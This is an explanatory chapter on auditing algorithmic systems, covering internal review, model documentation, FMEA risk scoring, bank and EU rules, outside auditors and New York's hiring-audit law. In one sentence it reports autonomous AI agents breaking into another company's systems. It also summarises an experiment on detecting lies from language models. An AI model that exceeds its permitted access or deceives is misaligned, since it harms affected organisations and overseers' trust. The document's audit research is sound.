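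| Reflection | Reviewers and developers, then a senior manager | Plan for fixes; design history file; final report | Release, release with limits or refuse |

During scoping, reviewers ask whom the system will affect and look for similar systems elsewhere, but do little work on the system itself. For the benefits office, this search would lead to Amsterdam's pilot. An impact assessment of the kind described earlier can serve as one of the documents.

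Mapping relies on interviews because decisions that are reasonable separately can combine badly. Suppose one team at the benefits office decides to contact flagged claimants only by post. Another decides to suspend payments if a claimant does not reply within 28 days. A third trains a model that gives higher scores to people who have moved. Together, these decisions mean the office will send letters to the people most likely to miss them, and suspend their payments when they do not reply.

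At the third stage, reviewers often find that records are scattered or missing. Raji and colleagues suggest that reviewers can require the developers to write the missing documents, or can write them on their own. A record written afterwards is weaker evidence because the writer already knows how the project turned out.

In testing, reviewers try to make the system fail in the ways they listed during mapping. They might submit the file of a claimant who has moved three times and whose payments are correct. They then update the list with what they find. In the last stage, they compare the results with the system's stated aims and agree on fixes with the developers. The design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, holds all the documents so that someone can later reconstruct why the team made each choice.

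Raji and colleagues illustrate the process with two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The reviewers find that it may not work for some autistic people or for people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less common. The project can go ahead after the developers retrain the model on more varied faces and turn the automatic trigger off by default. The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could end in a child's death, so the company might delay or cancel the project. Because the clients are invented, the examples cannot show whether a real company would turn down a paying client.

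### Reading a datasheet and a model card

A datasheet, like the one in Boyd's experiment with engineers, describes a dataset. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended uses, how its developers tested it and how well it works for different groups. A reviewer checks the two documents for gaps and for anything that contradicts what caseworkers say.

| Document | Question | Answer that should worry the reviewer |
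|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | How did each claim get into the data? | Investigators chose it after a tip-off |
| Datasheet | What does the recorded outcome mean? | "Overpaid" includes the office's own mistakes |
| Datasheet | What did the team remove or fill in? | It replaced missing incomes with the average |
| Datasheet | When does each fact enter the file? | Some appear only after an investigation begins |
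| Model card | What is the model for? | "Detecting fraud", although it learned from overpayments |
| Model card | Whose claims did the developers test it on? | Past claims from one district |
| Model card | What are the error rates, at which threshold and for which groups? | One accuracy figure for everybody |
| Model card | What are its known limitations? | None |

A reviewer who sees one reassuring figure can overlook a worrying one. In the photo booth example, 58% of the people in the training photographs were women, which looks fairly balanced, but about 78% were aged 45 or younger. A reviewer who checked only the balance between the sexes would have missed the skew in age.

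Developers tend to leave out the parts of a model's documentation that reviewers need most. In *What's Documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the limitations and evaluation sections were among those they most often left blank. Many of these models are experiments that nobody uses to make decisions about people, so a benefits office might document its models more fully. Its reviewers should still treat a blank section as a finding.

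A model card also leaves out most of the decision system, such as the 28-day rule for suspending payments. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) proposes a scorecard with 56 criteria that cover the data, model, code and whole system. The criteria come from existing literature and a focus group of experts.

Both kinds of document depend on the honesty and care of whoever wrote them. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes information that developers disclose from evidence that reviewers obtain through their own access to the system. The benefits office's reviewers should themselves recalculate at least a few of the reported figures, such as group B's false positive rate of 15%. If they cannot reproduce a figure, they have reason to distrust the rest.

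### Scoring what could go wrong

To decide what to test first, Raji and colleagues borrow failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers use for aircraft and medical devices. A team lists the ways a system could fail and works out the cause and effect of each. In a common version, it then scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores. The benefits office might start with these:

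| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office suspends payments to a claimant who never received its letter | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| The system flags a claimant because her employer reported her pay late | 5 | 8 | 2 | 80 |
| A faulty update suspends hundreds of payments at once | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |

The first failure could lead to someone losing her home. It is hard to detect, because in the office's records a claimant who never got the letter looks the same as one who ignored it. The second happens often, but a caseworker will notice it when opening the file. The third would be worse than the other two, though the office would soon find out about it from the telephone calls.

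Statisticians and engineers object to multiplying the scores because they are ranks. A rank shows which of two failures is more likely, but not by how much. If a likelihood score of 3 means one claim in 10,000 and a score of 8 means one in 50, the second failure is 200 times as frequent, but the calculation weights it only 2.7 times as heavily. The product is also sensitive to small disagreements. If another reviewer scored the first failure one point lower on each scale, its product would fall from 216 to 112.

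The most serious problem is that a low score on one scale can cancel a high score on another. The faulty update comes last in the table, below a late payslip, although it could leave hundreds of families without money. A severity override prevents this. Whenever a failure has a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product, the office could require the developers to fix it or the person responsible for the release to accept the risk in writing. American and German car industry bodies made a similar change in 2019, replacing the product in their joint handbook with tables that give severity the most weight.

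If the office telephones claimants and tries a second address before it suspends any payment, the first failure's likelihood might fall to 1 and its difficulty of detection to 4, which gives a product of 36. Its severity remains 9, so someone still has to sign for the remaining risk.

The override gives people under pressure a reason to score a severe failure as 8. The office can reduce this temptation by having claimants' advocates help set the severity scores. But no scoring method helps with a failure that nobody listed. Raji and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that risk-based methods miss the largest effects of new technology, such as the role of algorithms in the 2008 financial crisis, and they recommend adding open "what if" questions. They knew of no earlier use of FMEA for the ethical risks of AI in large-scale use, so its record in aviation supports this use only indirectly.

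### The release decision

When reviewers report that a model works less well for one group, developers will ask how large a gap is acceptable. According to Raji and colleagues, safety engineers usually set a tolerable level of risk, and organisations could do the same for ethical problems, though with difficulty. The office should write down these limits before anyone sees the results.

Suppose the office requires precision of at least 40% and a false positive rate of at most 10% in each group. Its system would fail because group B's false positive rate is 15%. If the office instead set its standard after seeing the results, it could pass the same system by requiring only equal precision.

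One named person should then decide whether to release the system, and must be able to refuse without losing a bonus or missing a target. If that person allows a release with limits, such as a ban on suspending payments after a flag, the permission should expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Otherwise, a temporary exception can easily become permanent.

The decision record should include dissent in the objector's own words, and the person who decides should have to answer it in writing. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had argued against launching in cold weather. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the engineers still opposed the launch. A written objection makes it harder for a senior person to claim ignorance later, though it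 does not guarantee a better decision, as the legal advice against Robodebt shows.

Approval should cover only the version that the reviewers examined, so they should repeat the tests after any retraining or change of threshold. If the office starts using the scores for something new, such as deciding whose payments to suspend, the reviewers should return to scoping. Changes outside the model should also prompt a review. For example, a new rule that gives claimants 14 days to reply instead of 28 would leave every error rate the same but make each wrongful flag more dangerous.

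### How banks review their models

American banks have reviewed their models formally for longer than most organisations. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, set out the approach in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), often called SR 11-7. They asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed.

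They thought that effective challenge depends on three things:

1. Incentives. The people who validate a model should have no stake in whether it passes, and the bank can tie their pay to the quality of their reviews.
2. Competence. They need the technical skill to criticise the model and should know the business that uses it.
3. Influence. They need explicit authority to challenge developers and take problems to someone senior enough to act.

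The regulators suggested judging reviewers' influence by results, such as recorded cases in which a review led the bank to change a model. The benefits office could apply the same test to its own reviewers. If they have approved 30 systems in a row without requiring a change, the review is a formality unless the developers are exceptionally good.

The regulators also warned against relying on a model's users to check it, because users rarely question a result that benefits them. A manager whose target is the amount of money recovered, for example, has little reason to complain that the system flags too many claims.

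A failure at JPMorgan Chase shows that challenge can weaken under a deadline even when the reviewers are skilled and work in a separate group. In January 2012, nine months after the regulators issued the guidance, the bank's reviewers approved a new model that estimated how much one of its trading units could lose on a bad day. According to the bank's inquiry, published in 2013, a spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. This doubled the divisor and probably halved the estimate of price volatility. The inquiry found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried under pressure and might have been too willing to overlook flaws. The unit lost more than $6 billion that year, though the model was only one of several causes.

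On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It keeps effective challenge, including the expectation that reviewers have expertise, independence and standing. But it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it no longer expects banks to review each model at least once a year. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to illegal or unsafe practices. At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

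The new guidance excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for both, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The framework covers safeguards such as human approval for important decisions and ways to reverse harmful actions, but imposes no new requirements on banks.

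A benefits office that copies the banks needs to change two definitions. The 2026 guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" and focuses on the bank's safety. A wrongful investigation harms the claimant far more than the office, so the office has to count harm to claimants directly. The guidance's definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and most fixed rules. It would probably have excluded Robodebt's income averaging, which needed review more than most models do.

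### What happened when organisations tried it

In *Operationalising AI Governance Through Ethics-Based Auditing* (2022), Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi followed AstraZeneca, a large drug company, for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit of how it applied its ethical principles to AI. They found that the main difficulties were familiar problems of running a large organisation. The company had to agree on common standards across units that made their own decisions, decide which systems the audit would cover, get staff to change how they worked, and find a way to measure whether any of this improved outcomes.

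These difficulties affect even a small office. If nobody agrees on what counts as an AI system, a team can avoid review by calling its model a spreadsheet. The difficulty of measuring outcomes also limits what the study can establish, because without those measurements a company cannot tell whether its audit protected anyone.

Benbouzid and colleagues tried their own review procedure on real machine-learning systems at two organisations. In this procedure, the reviewers first agree with the developers on a map of the system's life cycle, from defining the problem to using the model. Each critical phase needs an owner, documents and a justified decision on whether to continue. The reviewers then choose which risks to examine, collect evidence and report their findings.

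Some of the reviewers' tests compare the system with its specification. But the specification may be poor, so reviewers can also design their own tests. Benbouzid and colleagues also discuss having developers write a structured argument that their system is good enough to use, which gives reviewers specific assumptions to challenge. At the benefits office, such an argument would have to state that past investigations are a fair sample of claims, and a caseworker could immediately dispute that.

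Both pilots took place at organisations in the consortium behind the procedure, so the participants probably wanted it to succeed. Two pilots can show where a procedure is impractical, but not whether it leads to fairer decisions.

The clearest evidence that staff can complete a checklist without helping patients comes from surgery. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of operations after eight hospitals in different countries introduced a safety checklist. Ontario then pressed all its hospitals to use one. David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 of these hospitals for *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). The hospitals reported near-universal use, but deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and complications hardly changed.

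Staff may have ticked the boxes without holding the conversations the checklist was supposed to prompt, or Ontario's hospitals may already have been safer and had less to gain. The study compared only the three months before and after each hospital started using the checklist, so it could also have missed a small benefit. Even so, it shows that a high completion rate is poor evidence that a check works.

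Internal review of AI can also become a matter of completing forms. Deng and colleagues urge regulators to value real accountability over compliance with procedure. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions for the same reason. A team can tick yes to "Did you consider bias?" without having done the work, but would struggle to answer "Which groups did you compare, and what did you change as a result?" The office could also count how many reviews led to a fix, a limit or a refusal, and would learn more from this than from the number of completed forms.

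However demanding its questions, an internal review is carried out by people who share their organisation's interests. Raji and colleagues accept this, and also that an audit can turn into a way of managing the organisation's reputation. They regard internal review as one part of a wider system of checks.

### What the EU will require of providers

The EU's AI Act will make much of this process compulsory for providers of high-risk systems. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and then sells it or uses it under its own name. A vendor is usually a provider, and so is a benefits office that builds its own system. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so it would probably cover the office's model. The main duties are these:

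1. Risk management. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep doing so for as long as the system is in use.
2. Data governance. It must examine its data for likely biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
3. Documentation. It must describe the system's design, data and testing before the system goes on sale or into use, and keep the documents for ten years.
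4. Conformity assessment. It must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and do so again after a substantial modification.

The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it. For most stand-alone uses, including benefits, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The quality of that assessment therefore depends on its assessors' incentives, competence and influence, the same factors that worried bank regulators.

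European standards bodies are still writing the detailed technical standards. A provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. This will give small organisations something definite to follow, though neither a standard nor a checklist can determine the right target for a benefits model.

The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit and benefits. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives both dates. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies should not count on another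 delay.

The exemption for older systems that nobody significantly changes also gives a vendor a reason to leave an old system as it is, even if a review finds something worth fixing. Public authorities lose that exemption in August 2030, so a benefits office buying such a system should not sign a contract that runs past that date unless the vendor agrees to bring the system up to standard.

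## Using outside auditors

Outside auditors are not part of the organisation that built a system or the one that uses it, so they have less to lose from a bad result than staff reviewers do. But they usually depend on one of those organisations for information, and often for their fee. The value of an audit therefore depends largely on the terms that the auditor and the organisation agree before it starts.

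### Terms to settle first

Suppose the benefits office wants an outside audit of the model that flags claims. It has to settle five matters.

| Matter | Terms that weaken the audit | Terms that strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Question and standard | "Is the model fair?" | "Is the false positive rate at most 10% in each group?" |
| Selection and payment | The vendor picks the auditor and can replace it next year | A regulator picks the auditor, and the office pays a fixed fee |
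| Access | A demonstration on claims the vendor chose | A random sample of claims, the training records and interviews with staff |
| Publication | The office may withhold or edit the report | The auditor publishes on a fixed date, after removing personal data |
| Response | Nobody has to act | A named manager must fix each fault or explain in writing why not |

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a recent investigation with restrictive terms. After autonomous agents from the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. They worked on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Readers of such a report need to know these terms, because the investigation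 might have missed a fault outside the seven questions.

### Fixed criteria and open investigations

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, model what they call a criterion audit on the audit of company accounts. An independent, trained auditor decides whether a system meets the requirements of a particular law or standard. The criteria are public and specific enough that evidence can show whether the system meets each one. The auditor then publishes which criteria the system met and whether it passed overall. An impact assessment, by contrast, may list risks without giving a pass or fail result.

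The auditor can run the tests or check tests that the organisation ran. In the second approach, the organisation submits its evidence and the auditor verifies it, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues prefer this approach, partly because auditors who run the tests would have to judge their own work. The drawback is that the organisation chooses what to test. An auditor could confirm every figure the benefits office submitted without learning that nobody had tested how the system treats families with children.

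An open investigation starts from a question or a suspicion and follows the evidence. ProPublica's work on COMPAS and the study of hospital software by Obermeyer and colleagues are examples. Investigators who work without a company's cooperation can ask any question they like but are limited to whatever access they can get. Lam and colleagues do not count work without formal access as an audit, though they accept that it can expose faults and force companies to fix them.

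Tests of facial analysis software provide some evidence that publishing an outside audit leads companies to improve their products. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how well three companies' products classified photographs of 1,270 members of parliament as male or female. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women. Five companies are too few to prove that publicity caused the improvement, but the difference between the companies named in the first study and the other two makes it likely.

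A criterion audit would suit the benefits office for a yearly check because it is cheap to repeat and the results are comparable. It cannot find faults that its criteria don't cover, so the office should also let researchers investigate their own questions.

### Who selects and pays the auditor

Lam and colleagues warn about opinion shopping, in which a client looks for the auditor most likely to approve its system. They write that little or nothing prevents AI auditors from making their audits easy to pass, so a firm that adopts strict independence rules may lose business. They all work for BABL AI, which sells such audits, so they have seen these pressures but also have an interest in the market's growth.

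*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that auditors in other fields have been compromised when the party they audited selected, paid or employed them. Paying auditors in advance, as in the pymetrics audit, helps only a little if they also agree to leave some questions out.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment that changed this for a random group of factories. Each of these factories was randomly assigned an auditor, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians remeasured some of the emissions. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit. The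 factories also polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random selection would achieve without the repeat measurements. Auditors of a benefits model can also honestly disagree about which error rate matters, whereas a smokestack reading has a correct value. A regulator could still copy the arrangement by assigning the office an auditor, charging a fixed fee, and recalculating a sample of the auditor's figures.

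### What each kind of access reveals

An auditor who can only submit cases and see the results has black-box access. Other kinds of access let an auditor examine more of the system.

| Access | What an auditor of the benefits model could do | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit claims, change one fact at a time and see which claims the model flags | How close a claim came to the threshold |
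| Scores | Work out what a different threshold would do | How the model arrived at a score |
| Model internals | Read the weights and search for claims that the model handles badly | Whether a pattern in the data reflects real overpayments |
| Training data | Find that investigators checked one district twice as often as another | Which alternatives the developers rejected |
| Company records | Read complaints, earlier test results and objections from staff | Anything that nobody wrote down |

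In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a system, partly because it has far more possible inputs than anyone can try. A model that uses only 20 yes-or-no facts has 1,048,576 possible inputs, so 10,000 queries would cover less than 1% of them. An auditor who can see the internals can search directly for inputs that cause failures, and can also examine parts of the system separately and trace a fault to its cause. Explanations built only from a model's outputs can be misleading.

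Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results, which would show them where to look. They recommend that auditors state in every report what access they had.

Companies resist outside audits because they could lose trade secrets or expose personal data. Goyal and colleagues note that even querying a model can let outsiders work out some of its characteristics or extract some of its training data. Casper and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the company's premises or through an interface that lets them analyse the model without copying it, with legal penalties for leaks.

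The argument about internals is strongest for large models. The benefits rule described earlier has only three numbers, and an auditor who knew its form and could see exact scores could work them out from three well-chosen claims. But the auditor could not learn from any number of queries how investigators had picked the past claims that the office used to fit the rule. For a simple model, the training data and the office's records are therefore more useful to an auditor than the internals.

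### An experiment on access

Goyal and colleagues measured how much auditors gain from access compared with data and computing power. Their auditors were small neural networks trained to carry out an audit task. They varied how many queries each auditor could make, how much of the target model it could see, and how large it was, using size as their measure of computing power.

In the first task, the auditor had to estimate the gap between two groups in a model's average prediction. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data with five inputs, one of which marked group membership. They gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With a reasonably large auditor, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger auditor cut the error by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Seeing more of the model's internals cut it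 by only 1 to 3 points.

An auditor can measure the gap between two groups from the model's outputs alone, because the gap is the difference between the groups' average outputs. The main difficulty is chance error in small samples, which reading the model's weights would not reduce. The benefits system flags 12% of group A and 24% of group B. If an auditor samples 50 claims from each group, the typical chance error in the measured gap is 7.6 percentage points, more than half the size of the gap. With 2,000 claims from each group, it is 1.2 points.

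In the second task, the auditor had to detect whether a company had reported the model's real response to a query or substituted another. The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers for this task. When the auditor saw only the final prediction, it did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50, however many queries it made. Adding the score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Seeing the layer of calculations nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. Even with full access, the average AUROC was only about 0.69, though larger samples helped, up to about 100 queries for each model.

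In the last task, the auditor had to recognise when replies from four large language models were lies. One layer of internal access raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and deeper layers added little. With the most data and full access, the AUROC averaged 0.99 for the kind of lie the auditor had trained on, but 0.67 for other kinds.

### From small models to deployed ones

The result about group gaps probably applies to real systems, because the arithmetic of averages is the same for a model of any size. But data was easier to get in the experiment than it usually is, because the researchers could generate as many people as they liked and knew everyone's group. An auditor of the benefits office would need a representative sample of real claims, with a record of each claimant's group, and only the office could supply it. The experiment also did not cover error rates. To compare false positive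 rates, the auditor would need to know which claims contained an overpayment.

The figures for altered evidence are less likely to carry over to real audits. The classifiers had five inputs, and the researchers tested one kind of substitution. They trained each auditor on about 1,050 models for which they knew the right answer, while a real auditor might have no confirmed examples of tampering. Many of their charts also show the best of 64 runs, which makes the results look better than a typical run would. However, they tried only some auditor designs, so a better method might achieve more with the same access. The auditors also did poorly on unfamiliar lies, so an auditor tuned in one setting may not work in another.

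Their basic point about altered evidence does not depend on the figures. A bare "flag" or "no flag" doesn't show where it came from, so an auditor who receives only such answers, through the company, has to take them on trust. The benefits office could avoid this by letting the auditor run the model directly and compare the results with the letters claimants received. The cryptographic commitment that Kroll and colleagues proposed would also help, because it would show that the audited rule is the one the office uses.

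### New York's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software, and it has enforced the requirement since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The auditor must calculate impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

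New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can report a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still comply, although other discrimination laws apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The law's scope is also narrow. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

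For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if they were looking for work, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such software, might have decided that the law did not cover its software, or might have hidden the report where searchers could not find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer complied. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates,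 and the search took place only months after enforcement began, so the share may differ in other sectors and may have changed since.

### What the published audits leave out

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. These reports may not be representative, because auditors told researchers in a companion study that, in their experience, many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two areas.

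An employer has a reason to hide bad results. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at no more than $547,500 a year, while a published report could become evidence in a much larger discrimination case. Their data are what one would expect if employers hid bad results, but do not prove that they do.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 public reports they could find up to early November 2024. Most did not suggest a violation of the four-fifths rule. But many had serious gaps, including missing information about applicants' race or sex, unclear pooling of data from different sources, and problematic use of "test data". Gerchick and colleagues calculated that the missing information could often hide a ratio below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

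For example, suppose an employer knows the race of 800 of its 1,000 applicants:

| Applicants | Number | Selected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| Black | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Race not recorded | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The report would give Black applicants a ratio of 45/50, or 0.90. Suppose the people with no recorded race are 100 White applicants, of whom the tool selected 40, and 100 Black applicants, of whom it selected 20. The true selection rates are then 48.6% for White applicants and 36.7% for Black applicants, and the ratio is 0.75. Readers could not detect the difference from the published ratio. An auditor could at least report how many applicants had no recorded race and how low the ratio might be.

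The city's rules also let auditors leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because small numbers give unreliable ratios. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. The statistical concern is sound, but the audit then gives these applicants no protection.

### The Comptroller audits the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how well the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Timko and Schmidt give the fullest summary in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post for a consultancy that helps employers with the audits the law requires.

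The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the company had posted the results. One company could account for several potential violations, and nobody had confirmed them, so the number of companies that broke the law is unknown. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published none.

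DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department's reviewers did not follow the formal enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office about possible violations, although both were available.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working hotline, most candidates could not know that a tool covered by the law had rejected them, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance.

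The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations in the report. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows the department to investigate proactively, though Wright and colleagues had understood it to give the department no such power.

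Not all lawmakers elsewhere are copying New York. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that Connecticut's new law on employment tools, which starts in October 2027, requires notices to applicants and workers but no bias audit. Courts there may consider an employer's bias testing in a discrimination case, which gives employers a reason to test, but the law doesn't specify how. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

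### A standard that poor tests can meet

A more detailed standard might seem to be the remedy for New York's problems, but it also has to demand the right things. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined a standard for software that American forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA. The software compares DNA from a crime scene, often a mixture from several people, with a suspect's DNA. It then calculates a likelihood ratio:

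likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed / probability if the suspect did not

A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture as if it is not. The ratio depends partly on human judgement, because an analyst must estimate how many people contributed.

Before a laboratory uses the software on real cases, it must test which kinds of sample the software can handle. ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, sets requirements for these tests. Jin and colleagues treat the tests as audits, but laboratories conduct them on their own use of the software, so the study is evidence about how standards work, not about auditor independence.

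An analysis of five public test reports concluded that all five could pass as compliant with ASB 018, yet all fell short of the standard's purpose, which was to make laboratories restrict the use of the software where it had failed. The laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. They mainly tested the software's performance, although the standard envisages tests of the wider system, including the people who use it. The reports also left out details that an outsider would need to check the laboratories' claims.

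Jin and colleagues trace this to the standard's wording. It leaves important terms undefined and tells laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they can do with little or no testing.

The gaps matter because judges rely on these tests. In two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples were outside the range the laboratory had tested. In another, the court treated compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the evidence. A laboratory that complies without setting proper limits can therefore gain credibility in court and leave the defence with one less ground for objection. Five reports are too few to show how common this is, and the study did not establish that the software gave a wrong answer in any case.

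The benefits office could make the same mistake with a rule that auditors must "consider differences between groups", since auditors could meet it by holding a discussion. A better rule would require them to report the false positive rate for every group with at least 200 correct claims, and would bar the office from using the model if any rate exceeded 10%. But Lam and colleagues warn that very narrow requirements turn an audit into a checklist. The office can guard against that by requiring auditors to run a minimum set of tests and to report any serious problem they find outside those tests.

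### Public registers and rules for auditors

Outsiders cannot investigate a system they have never heard of. A public algorithm register lists the systems that a government uses, usually with their purpose and a contact. New York City publishes an annual list of its agencies' algorithmic tools. City & State (2026) reported in August that a state audit had found that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that its March report had listed a record number of tools. That could mean that agencies are reporting more thoroughly or just using more tools.

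Britain made its register compulsory for central departments in early 2024, but *The Guardian* reported that November that no department had registered a system since then. The government published a batch of entries the next month. Entries can also be wrong. Amsterdam's register still described Smart Check favorably long after the pilot had failed. Someone needs to check a register against independent records, such as software contracts and payments to vendors, and remove claims that later tests have contradicted.

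Governments can also regulate the auditors. California legislators proposed two approaches in 2025, though bills often change before a final vote. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing audits that state law requires. The agency would have published information about them and let people report misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits.

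Enrolment makes it easier to trace a bad auditor but does not show that an enrolled auditor is competent. Certification with legal protection gives companies a strong reason to take part. It also gives them more reason to shop for a lenient certifier, who would be selling protection from lawsuits as well as a good report. A state that offers such protection should therefore choose the certifier itself, or withdraw the protection if repeating the tests gives a different result.

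### Whether a weak audit is better than none

Critics use the term audit-washing for audits that distract from a harm or excuse it. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and vendors have described Local Law 144 audits as if they were full evaluations of bias, although the audits cover much less. A rejected candidate might give up a valid complaint because an audit seems to have cleared the tool.

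Defenders of imperfect audits can reply that New York's law produced 116 reports that probably would not have been public otherwise. Researchers used these reports to find the law's weaknesses, and the researchers' publications identified the 32 companies that the city reviewed and the Comptroller then re-examined. Accounting also took a long time to develop its safeguards. Lam and colleagues say that strong rules on the independence of financial auditors have two hundred years of history.

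Both sides have a point, because a lenient audit gives little information when a system passes and a good deal when it fails. Suppose 30% of hiring tools are seriously biased, and an audit passes 95% of the sound tools and 70% of the biased ones. The chance that a tool is biased, given its result, is:

After a pass: (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 24%

After a fail: (0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 72%

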